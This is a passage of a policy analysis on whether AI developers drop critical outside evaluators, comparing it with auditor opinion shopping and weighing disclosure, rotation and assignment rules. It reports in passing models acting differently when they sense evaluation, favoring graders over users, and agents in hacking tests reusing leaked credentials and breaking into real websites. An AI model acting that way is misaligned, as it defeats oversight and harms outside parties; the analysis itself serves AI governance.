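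On this account, Apollo declined, and Anthropic did not drop it. But Anthropic released the model in early February, less than two weeks after Apollo first got access. An evaluator that needs months and gets days may have little choice but to decline, so the case falls somewhere between a free decision and a departure over terms. Nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic kept the time short on purpose, and METR had also been short of time at OpenAI.

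Apollo Research is also missing from the evaluators that Anthropic named in October 2026, which is the closest any evaluator in these histories came to disappearing. Apollo was probably interested, because it had written two weeks earlier that it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. But Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organizations and named only one of them, Hugging Face. Apollo may have been another, or it may have been busy arranging its pilot with OpenAI. The omission was probably not punishment for Apollo's advice on Opus 4, because it came 17 months later, after at least two more rounds of access.

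Apollo Research has done a lot of joint research with OpenAI. It describes studies that stress-tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training, showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen, and found that models can come to favor a grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. These results are unwelcome for a company that sells the models, but OpenAI helped produce them and could take some of the credit, so they test its tolerance for unfavorable findings less than a critical report by an outsider would.

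Apollo's pre-release tests are better evidence of how developers treat evaluators after unfavorable findings. In one of them, GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspecting that it was in an alignment test, and OpenAI still had Apollo test its next major model. The trade publication Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's assessments, the newer model tried to work out what Apollo was measuring and was completely wrong in about 70% of samples.

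Apollo announced its pilot with OpenAI in November 2026, seven weeks after publicly calling outside evaluators' access insufficient. The dispute over the pilot's scope isn't evidence of retaliation, because it began before Apollo had published any findings from the pilot.

### Google, Meta and xAI

There is almost no public record of how the other large American developers treated evaluators after unfavorable findings. METR has not published any evaluation of a Google, Meta or xAI model made in partnership with the developer. It says that xAI, now part of SpaceX, has given it access and free use of models, so the two have or had a relationship. But without a published finding, outsiders cannot compare what METR found with what happened next.

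Google and Meta both took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR explained, in a text reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, that it wrote a private report for each company, and that the company could then approve the use of non-public evidence. METR may have given Google or Meta unfavorable findings that were never made public. If either company declined to take part again, outsiders could not tell whether its private report was the reason.

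Google has become somewhat more open about its testers. It named none for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but when it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, and the security companies Vaultis and Dreadnode. However, Google did not consider Gemini 3.1 Pro a new flagship. If outside tests are due only for flagships, a developer can avoid them by calling a release something else.

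The absence of known retaliation by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba should not count in their favor. METR tested DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models without the companies' involvement, so they had no invitation to withdraw. OpenAI and Anthropic have let evaluators publish criticism, which makes it possible to see how they respond.

### The employee who dealt with METR

The most direct accusation of retaliation comes from Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI until the company fired him and two colleagues around the beginning of October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said, "Talking to METR was my job."

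His two colleagues gave different accounts. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Mikita Balesni said the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including violations of its rules for handling information, and it did not link the firings to METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not give details.

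Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be broadly accurate. OpenAI may have thought something he told METR breached its information policy, while he thought it was part of helping an investigation. That would not amount to dropping an evaluator for its findings, though METR's next contact at OpenAI will probably be more careful about what they share.

In their letter, the three worried that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI continued the work, signing the pilot with METR about six weeks later. It is less clear whether OpenAI reduced access. The pilots give evaluators less than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September, but there is no public evidence that the firings were the reason.

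### Lapses that could have justified a change

Several evaluators made mistakes in 2026 that a careful client might have seen as reason to replace them. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

In the UK AI Security Institute's test, AI agents had to break into simulated networks. The institute deliberately gave them internet access to download tools but didn't tell them clearly how they could use it. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved a model or models from another developer. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, although the setup didn't work. The institute contained the activity about an hour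 after detecting it on 28 July and informed OpenAI on 3 August.

Irregular, the other evaluator, had meant to isolate its test from the internet, but a configuration error left it connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials for it. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and paused the tests.

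The institute's self-reported mistake would have given OpenAI a good pretext to drop it for breaking GPT-5.5's safeguards in the spring. OpenAI instead said it looked forward to continuing both partnerships, though this was a statement of intent rather than a renewal. OpenAI was also poorly placed to criticize anyone over containment, because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and it would have been awkward to turn away a government body that had just reported its own mistake.

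METR (2026) disclosed at the end of August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March and had spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident. It described both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shut METR out over the incidents. Anthropic announced the employee-like access six weeks after the disclosure, and OpenAI signed its pilot a month after that.

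The lapses will make future changes harder to interpret. OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside tests with internet access or lowered safeguards. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organization testing its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to best practices. If an evaluator loses access in 2027, the new rules could well be the reason, rather than an unfavorable finding.

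### How much the renewals prove

Nine of the ten rows in the table have a known next engagement, and in all nine the developer invited the evaluator back. This sample is too small to rule out a substantial drop rate. If developers dropped evaluators after 28% of adverse findings, nine renewals in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The rows also aren't independent, because seven of the ten come from METR. If each of the five relationships counts only once, the same calculation allows a drop rate of up to 45%.

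In Lennox's American sample, about 11% of companies that received an unfavorable audit opinion dismissed their auditor the following year. If AI developers dismissed evaluators at the same rate, there would be no dismissals in nine cases about 35% of the time (0.89⁹ ≈ 0.35). The AI record is therefore compatible with the amount of opinion shopping found among audit clients, but it is evidence against developers routinely dropping their critics.

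The timing of the renewals also affects how informative they are. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by the end of September METR's president had given the US Senate written testimony about the incident. Apollo's chief executive has also testified to the Senate about misaligned AI. If OpenAI had dropped either organization that autumn, it would have made headlines. Earlier renewals, such as METR's after its complaint about o3, are more informative because hardly anyone would have noticed a quiet departure.

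Suppose again, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a developer shops for opinions, and that shoppers drop a critical evaluator 60% of the time and other developers do so 30% of the time. Two renewals, such as METR's after o3 and Apollo's after GPT-5.5, would lower the chance that the developer is a shopper from 20% to about 8%. If public pressure then reduced the drop rates to 10% for shoppers and 5% for other developers, another renewal would lower that chance by less than half a percentage point. The November pilots are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do in a year with less public pressure.

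These evaluators were also unusually hard to drop quietly. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, has its own audience and takes no payment from developers. If it loses access, it can say so publicly, and journalists will report it. A small commercial firm bound by a confidentiality clause has none of these advantages, and its departure would probably leave no trace. The best-known evaluators' continued access is therefore poor evidence of how developers treat the others, particularly as the table would not include critical reports that were never published.

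Most of the findings also caused the developer few problems. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in May and told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the most serious risk level. Apollo advised against releasing a model, but it was an early version that Anthropic could still change. None of the evaluators in the table publicly told a developer that a finished model was too dangerous to release. Hashim complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that a private company was "grading its own homework" and that the labs make the final decision on releases. If an evaluator can't stop a release, the developer has less reason to get rid of that evaluator. It is unknown how a developer would treat an evaluator whose finding could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

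Some evidence also suggests that the possibility of losing future invitations affects what evaluators write. In a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. During the investigation, it was aware that it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

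METR had also changed the report in response to OpenAI's comments, making corrections and editing its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Two months earlier, in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had said that OpenAI's review led to no changes in conclusions, takeaways or tone. Edits to tone can make a report fairer, and OpenAI's staff knew things about the incident that METR didn't. METR deserves credit for its candor about the pressure on it, which few assessors in any field match. Although it had never lost its place at OpenAI over a finding, the thought that developers might stop inviting outsiders still affected how it wrote the report.

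## Rules that expose or prevent switching

Regulators have tried for decades to protect auditors and rating agencies from the kind of pressure that METR described in its report on the Hugging Face break-in. They have made companies announce a change of auditor, required disclosure of private previews, taken the choice of assessor away from managers, required changes of assessor on a schedule, and given rival assessors access to the evidence. No single measure covers all four points at which a client can shop for a better opinion (choice, preview, publication and renewal), and few have been properly tested.

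### Announcing a change of auditor

A listed US company that changes its auditor must tell investors within four business days, under Item 4.01 of a filing called Form 8-K. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, sets out what the company must include. The SEC expanded these rules in 1988 with opinion shopping specifically in mind. The company has to disclose:

- whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor chose to leave
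- whether the auditor's opinion in either of the past two years was anything other than clean
- whether the audit committee or the board recommended or approved the change
- any disagreement in that period that was serious enough for the auditor to have mentioned it in its report if the two sides had not settled it
- certain warnings from the auditor, such as that it could no longer rely on what managers told it
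- whether the company had already consulted the new auditor about the opinion it might give or about a matter in dispute with the old one

The company must also ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and must file the letter publicly.

These rules mainly affect renewal, because they make a dismissal more suspicious and so more damaging to the client. The question about earlier consultations also covers previews. Companies must report even settled disagreements, so a filing can reveal a dispute that ended in a clean opinion. But a company has to file the notice only when it changes auditors, so it never has to if the auditor gives way and stays.

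Disclosure hasn't stopped opinion shopping. Lennox found it among American companies in the 1990s, when Item 304 already applied, and later studies found it after Sarbanes-Oxley. The rules may still have reduced it, but this is hard to measure without a comparable group of US companies that could change auditors in secret. One weakness is that companies don't have to explain the change, and only about a fifth of those in Lennox's sample did. Each disclosure takes only a few pages, though companies that switch for ordinary reasons also come under suspicion. Since 2017, US audit firms have also had to name the partner in charge of each audit, so outsiders can notice if a company keeps the firm but gets a different partner.

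In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires an auditor that leaves a public interest company (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) to always give its reasons. The company must send the auditor's statement to its shareholders unless it persuades a court that the auditor is seeking "needless publicity for defamatory matter". An auditor has less reason than its client to hide a disagreement, but it may still give a bland explanation to avoid alarming other clients. An earlier version of this duty was in force for most of the period in which Lennox found opinion shopping by British companies.

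The European Union goes further and lets a company dismiss its auditor during the auditor's term only on proper grounds, which don't include a difference of opinion about accounting treatment or audit procedures. The company and the auditor must both explain an early departure to the regulator. The protection ends with the term, so a company can still wait until then and choose another auditor.

A ban on early dismissal would do little to protect an AI evaluator hired for one model at a time, because its contract ends before the developer has any need to dismiss it. The ban would be useful under a three-year contract covering every major release. But the evaluator's skills might be out of date by the second year, so the ban would have to allow dismissal for poor work, as judged by someone other than the developer.

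### Making previews visible

EU law requires rating agencies to publish a list of the issuers and bonds submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer then hires another agency. The SEC proposed in 2009 that issuers disclose their preliminary ratings but never adopted the rule. The EU rule roughly creates the conditions under which Sangiorgi and Spatt predict that issuers no longer benefit from hiding a low rating.

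That prediction is the main argument for the rule, but there is little direct evidence that the rule changed issuers' behavior. Issuers can also avoid it. A bank that discusses a hypothetical deal with an agency may not count as having submitted anything, and a bank that can predict an agency's rating from its published method doesn't need to ask.

The AI equivalent would be a list, published with each model, of every outside organization that had access to it before release. A developer could withhold the list until release day to keep the model secret, and could identify an evaluator by a code if publicity would make it a target for hackers. The list would have prevented the worst problem in the public record, which is that outsiders don't know which engagements are missing. Its main drawback is that some developers might consult fewer evaluators, since people would ask about any listed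 evaluator without a published result. That would be a loss if a developer left out an evaluator that would have found a problem.

### Taking the choice away from managers

Since Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit committees of listed US companies have been responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. In the EU, when a listed company appoints a new auditor, its audit committee must usually put forward at least two candidates and state which it prefers. If the board proposes a different one, it must explain why. Together, these rules affect both the initial choice of auditor and renewal.

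The evidence that audit committees prevent opinion shopping is mixed. The committees in Lennox's sample couldn't stop many of the suspicious dismissals, and researchers still found successful opinion shopping after audit committees gained formal power over the auditor. A committee also depends on managers for much of its information, and independent directors may have as much reason as managers to want a clean opinion. Still, giving the board committees in the White House accord a vote on the external auditor would be an easy improvement.

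A stronger remedy takes the choice of assessor away from the client. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board with an investor majority to assign a rating agency to each new structured bond. The board could have used a lottery or a rotation, and issuers could still have bought further ratings. Congress replaced the plan with a study in the final Dodd-Frank Act. The SEC published the study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but never set up an assignment system.

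The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, had others recheck some of the readings and, in the second year, paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

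The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of random assignment. The rechecks probably mattered a lot, and they would be much harder to do for AI because no instrument can confirm whether a developer's monitoring would catch a deceptive model. But the result shows that third-party auditors can quickly become far more honest when the client stops choosing and paying them.

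Random assignment breaks the link between an evaluator's report and its next job. If an independent body picks one of three qualified evaluators by lottery for each model, each has a one-in-three chance of the next job whatever it writes, so a candid report no longer makes it more likely to be dropped. Each risk area would need its own lottery, since a biology specialist can't test a model's hacking ability. Some areas may have only one or two qualified groups, and a lottery between two gives each a one-in-two chance of the next job even if its work is poor.

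Some proposals would model an AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and is funded by the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists several undecided points, including how to finance the body and whether its access to frontier models would be guaranteed or left to each lab. If a lab can refuse access, the body has the same weakness as a private evaluator. If a compulsory levy funds it, no single developer can punish it by leaving, though developers might still lobby together to weaken it.

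### Forcing a change on a schedule

EU rules generally require listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The old firm then can't return for four years. A narrower rule stops a rating agency from rating resecuritizations, which are bonds built out of other packaged bonds, from the same originator for more than four years, with exemptions for small agencies.

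Rotation limits how much an assessor can lose by being candid, because the relationship will end anyway. Italy, which introduced mandatory rotation for listed companies in the 1970s, let an auditor serve three terms of three years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that companies' accounts were more conservative in the third term, when the auditor could not be renewed, than in the first two. They interpret this as auditors working more strictly when they can't be reappointed. Conservative accounts are only an indirect measure of audit quality, and by the third term the auditor also knows the client better.

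Rotation also gives a company regular opportunities to shop. Everyone expects a change in the tenth year, so picking a more lenient firm then attracts no suspicion. But if fixed terms made ordinary turnover rare, a developer that dismissed an evaluator early would arouse much more suspicion.

Mandatory rotation would be a heavy burden for AI developers, because each new embedded evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. A developer could also run out of good evaluators after two or three changes. Rotating only the people who lead an evaluation would lose less knowledge, but it would not reduce their organization's incentive to keep the client. A single long, nonrenewable term seems more suitable, especially if the next evaluator starts a few months before the old one leaves.

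### Letting rivals see the evidence

SEC Rule 17g-5 is meant to encourage second opinions the client hasn't requested. Since 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate a structured bond has had to put everything it gives that agency on a protected website. Other registered agencies can use the information to publish their own ratings. Agencies that look at ten or more deals a year must rate at least a tenth of them, so they can't use the websites just to study their rivals' business.

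The rule targets the choice of agency and the publication of ratings, because a bank can't deny data to a strict agency it rejects. But agencies have seldom used the rule to publish ratings of new deals, because nobody pays for an unsolicited rating and an agency that criticizes a bank's bond may lose that bank's future business.

A rule for AI developers might require them to give any qualified evaluator the same access as the one they chose. METR and some other nonprofits might use this access, since donors rather than clients pay for their work. But each additional organization with access to an unreleased model, or a version with fewer safeguards, is another place from which it could leak. The two containment failures and the attacks on METR in 2026 show that this risk is real. Giving other evaluators the first evaluator's records, including its test results and transcripts, would be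 safer than giving them access to the model itself.

### What the evaluators are asking for

The disclosure standard AEF-1 is the furthest along of the AI proposals. An evaluator that follows it discloses its working conditions, so readers can see if the developer restricted its scope or controlled publication. According to the AI Evaluator Forum, early adopters include METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The standard does a little to address the developer's choice of evaluator, by setting minimum conditions, and more to address its control over publication. It does least about renewal, because an evaluator that isn't invited back has no new evaluation to report on. The standard places little burden on an honest evaluator, but a developer can avoid it by hiring an evaluator that doesn't use it.

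The forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 goes further. It asks developers to embed several organizations in each company and let them explain where their conclusions differ. It says redactions should be temporary and made only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and evaluators should be able to contact the board promptly without managers filtering what they say. It also says an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, which would probably rule out Accenture at Anthropic and OpenAI.

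The letter also calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation if they reach unflattering conclusions by reasonable methods. This includes shielding them from retaliatory lawsuits and arranging funding so that they can trust it will continue. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among those who signed in a personal capacity, and organizations like theirs would benefit from guaranteed funding. That is a reason to ask who would control the money, though it doesn't make the request wrong.

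In the earlier example of an assessor deciding whether to soften a report, candor had an expected cost of $1.2 million and softening $0.5 million. If a fund replaced 60% of what the assessor would lose by being candid, candor would cost $0.48 million, slightly less than softening, so the assessor would report honestly. Guaranteed funding can therefore work even if it covers only part of the loss, but it does little for an evaluator that mainly fears losing access. The letter's protection would have to cover access as well, perhaps by guaranteeing a critical evaluator access to the next major model on the same terms.

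*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the nonprofit AVERI, proposes standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. It also proposes mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Standard terms would help most when a developer is choosing an evaluator, because the developer couldn't offer the work to whoever accepted the least access. They would also make it possible to compare a new evaluator's conclusions fairly with its predecessor's.

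The paper also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the US audit regulator, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Choi and colleagues found that opinion shopping fell after the US regulator began work, but the fall didn't last. An oversight body might therefore need to keep looking for suspicious changes of auditor, rather than rely on the initial fear of inspection.

Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits of AI companies that sell to them, and to make insurance a condition of such sales. Both measures would make it costly for a developer to drop an unwelcome evaluator without hiring another, though neither targets switching. They also call for urgent exploration of alternatives to having the audited company pay.

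### The bills in Congress

The fullest legislative proposal first appeared in June as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its section 112 would require large developers to hire an independent verification organization, or verifier, licensed by CAISI. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced a successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether those frameworks are adequate. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the June draft's broader framework.

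| Provision | June draft, section 112 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Audit: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years. Verifier: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer; only verifiers need a license |
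| Payment and ownership | The regulator writes the rules | Same for verifiers. An auditor's pay can't depend on its findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Who receives the report | The government | A verifier sends it to the government and the developer simultaneously; an auditor reports to the developer |
| What the public sees | Only the government's summaries of findings across audits | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
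| Duty to announce a change of assessor | None | None |

Neither text requires a developer to announce that it has replaced its verifier, give a reason or let the old verifier respond. Under the June draft, the developer would send the government a report naming the verifier after each assessment, so officials could notice a change by comparing two reports. The public couldn't, because the draft exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. Under the FRONTIER Act, readers could compare the signatures on published reports, but a change might not show for months. A developer that expected a bad report could also replace the verifier before the report was finished.

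The regulator could close this gap without a new law by requiring notice when a developer changes verifiers. Both texts let it ask for additional information in the developer's report and write further rules for verifiers. The FRONTIER Act also calls for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on threats to verifiers' independence, and that report could include a count of dismissals.

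Sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time helps at the preview stage, because the developer can't withhold a finished report. But the bill doesn't stop the developer from arguing over earlier drafts. It also lets a verifier subcontract part of the work to specialists. Without changing verifiers, a developer that disliked one specialist's findings could press the verifier to use another, much as Enron had Carl Bass taken off its audit.

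Under both texts, a verifier can lose its license if models it has verified turn out not to have been safe enough. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception if the verifier identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer didn't carry out. A verifier that softened a report for one client would therefore risk its business with all of them, and reporting candidly would protect that business.

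Both texts also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct, which weakens another incentive to be strict. Reynolds and Francis thought fear of lawsuits was one of the main reasons auditors were strict with their largest clients. Without some protection, small nonprofits might be unable to get insurance and would leave the work to large consultancies. A better compromise might be to protect a verifier only for problems it reported, as the exception for licenses does.

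Under another provision of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. A verifier's finding could then stop a product worth billions of dollars. A safety regime should have this power, but it greatly increases what a developer gains from a lenient verifier, which makes the lack of a requirement to give notice of a change of verifier more serious.

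The protections would also be slow to take effect. The government would have up to 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one with capacity. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as its latest action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. A rival draft, which Anthropic had been circulating and Politico published in October, would not require evaluators to have a license.

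### The European code and state laws

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, comes closest to regulating the first choice. Signatories should explain their choice of outside evaluators, or why they used none, in a report to the EU's AI Office. They don't have to publish that report. The code doesn't require them to explain why an evaluator from the previous report is missing, though the AI Office could ask. The AI Office receives all the reports, so it is better placed than any outsider to notice a pattern.

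California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but leaves the choice to the developer. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (June 2026) reported that two state legislators were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to set standards for independent assessments. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area, so if Congress passed it without a notice requirement, a state probably couldn't add one.

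A legal duty to have an audit can also achieve little if the client can satisfy it with a narrow one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law whose required audits of AI hiring tools appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The same could happen with AI safety audits if the rules control who the assessor is but let the developer decide what the audit covers.

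### A model notice for AI evaluators

An AI version of the Item 304 notice would have to cover more than dismissals, because most evaluator engagements end without one. Any of three events could trigger the notice: a developer doesn't invite back an evaluator that tested either of its last two major models, it offers that evaluator substantially less access or freedom to publish, or the evaluator withdraws. The developer would publish the notice within four business days of the decision, and no later than the model's release. The table shows what the notice might contain in a fictional case.

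| Item | What the developer must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | Who ended or changed the arrangement, and when | The developer decided on 1 March not to invite Evaluator A to test its next model. A was available. |
| 2. Findings | A's main conclusions for the last two models, including unpublished ones | The last model could help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computers. The method is in a confidential annex. |
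| 3. Disagreements | Serious disputes about methods, scope or wording, settled or not | The developer thought A's test network was unrealistic. A disagreed and kept its conclusion. |
| 4. Restrictions | Refused requests for access, and redactions that A says affected its conclusions | The developer refused A a version without safeguards. |
| 5. Decision | Who made the decision, and whether the board's safety committee approved it | The head of security decided. The committee had seen A's report but didn't vote. |
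| 6. Consultations | Whether the developer discussed the disputed findings with a possible replacement | In January, Evaluator B told the developer that it would use a different test network. |
| 7. Replacement | Who takes over, and how its terms differ | B takes over hacking tests with three weeks instead of five, and needs approval to publish. |
| 8. Financial ties | Payments and other business with A and B | A took no fee. B also sells security services to the developer. |
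| 9. Reason | The developer's explanation | B has more experience with hospital systems. |
| 10. A's reply | A letter stating whether it agrees with items 1 to 9 | A agrees with items 1 to 8 and adds that it had offered to rebuild its test network. |

This example doesn't prove opinion shopping, because B may know more about hospitals and A's network may have been unrealistic. But the notice shows that the new evaluator has less time and less freedom to publish, which greater expertise doesn't explain. Without the notice, the only public sign might have been A's absence from a system card.

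The notice goes beyond Item 304 by requiring a reason and a comparison of terms. Both matter more for AI evaluators than for company auditors, whose work follows common standards. The contract would have to release A from its confidentiality duties so that A could write the letter. It should also let B ask A about A's findings. Item 304 does this in part by making a company disclose whether it has let its old auditor answer the new one's questions.

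The strongest reason to keep parts of a notice secret is that they may contain dangerous details. A one-line finding about hacking would usually be safe to publish. For a pathogen, though, even naming the risk area might reveal a particular weakness in the model, so the developer could send items 2 and 3 to CAISI or another government body and publish the rest. If the developer withheld the whole notice, the remedy would fail when the evaluator had found something serious.

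There would be few notices. If developers made 40 renewal decisions a year, as assumed earlier, and 30% of them ended in a departure, there would be 12 notices, or a few more if narrowed access also counted. The developer would take much of the content from documents it already has. Evaluators would bear the larger burden, because a public dispute might make other developers reluctant to hire them. Some would write a bland letter to avoid a dispute.

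Even without a law, an evaluator could ask for the notice as a condition of its next contract, when the developer wants the evaluator's name on a system card and has not yet seen any findings. Well-known groups such as METR have the best chance of getting it, though they need it less than small commercial firms, whose absence journalists would not spot. If the AI Evaluator Forum added the notice to AEF-1, smaller evaluators could point to a common standard rather than ask for a special favor.
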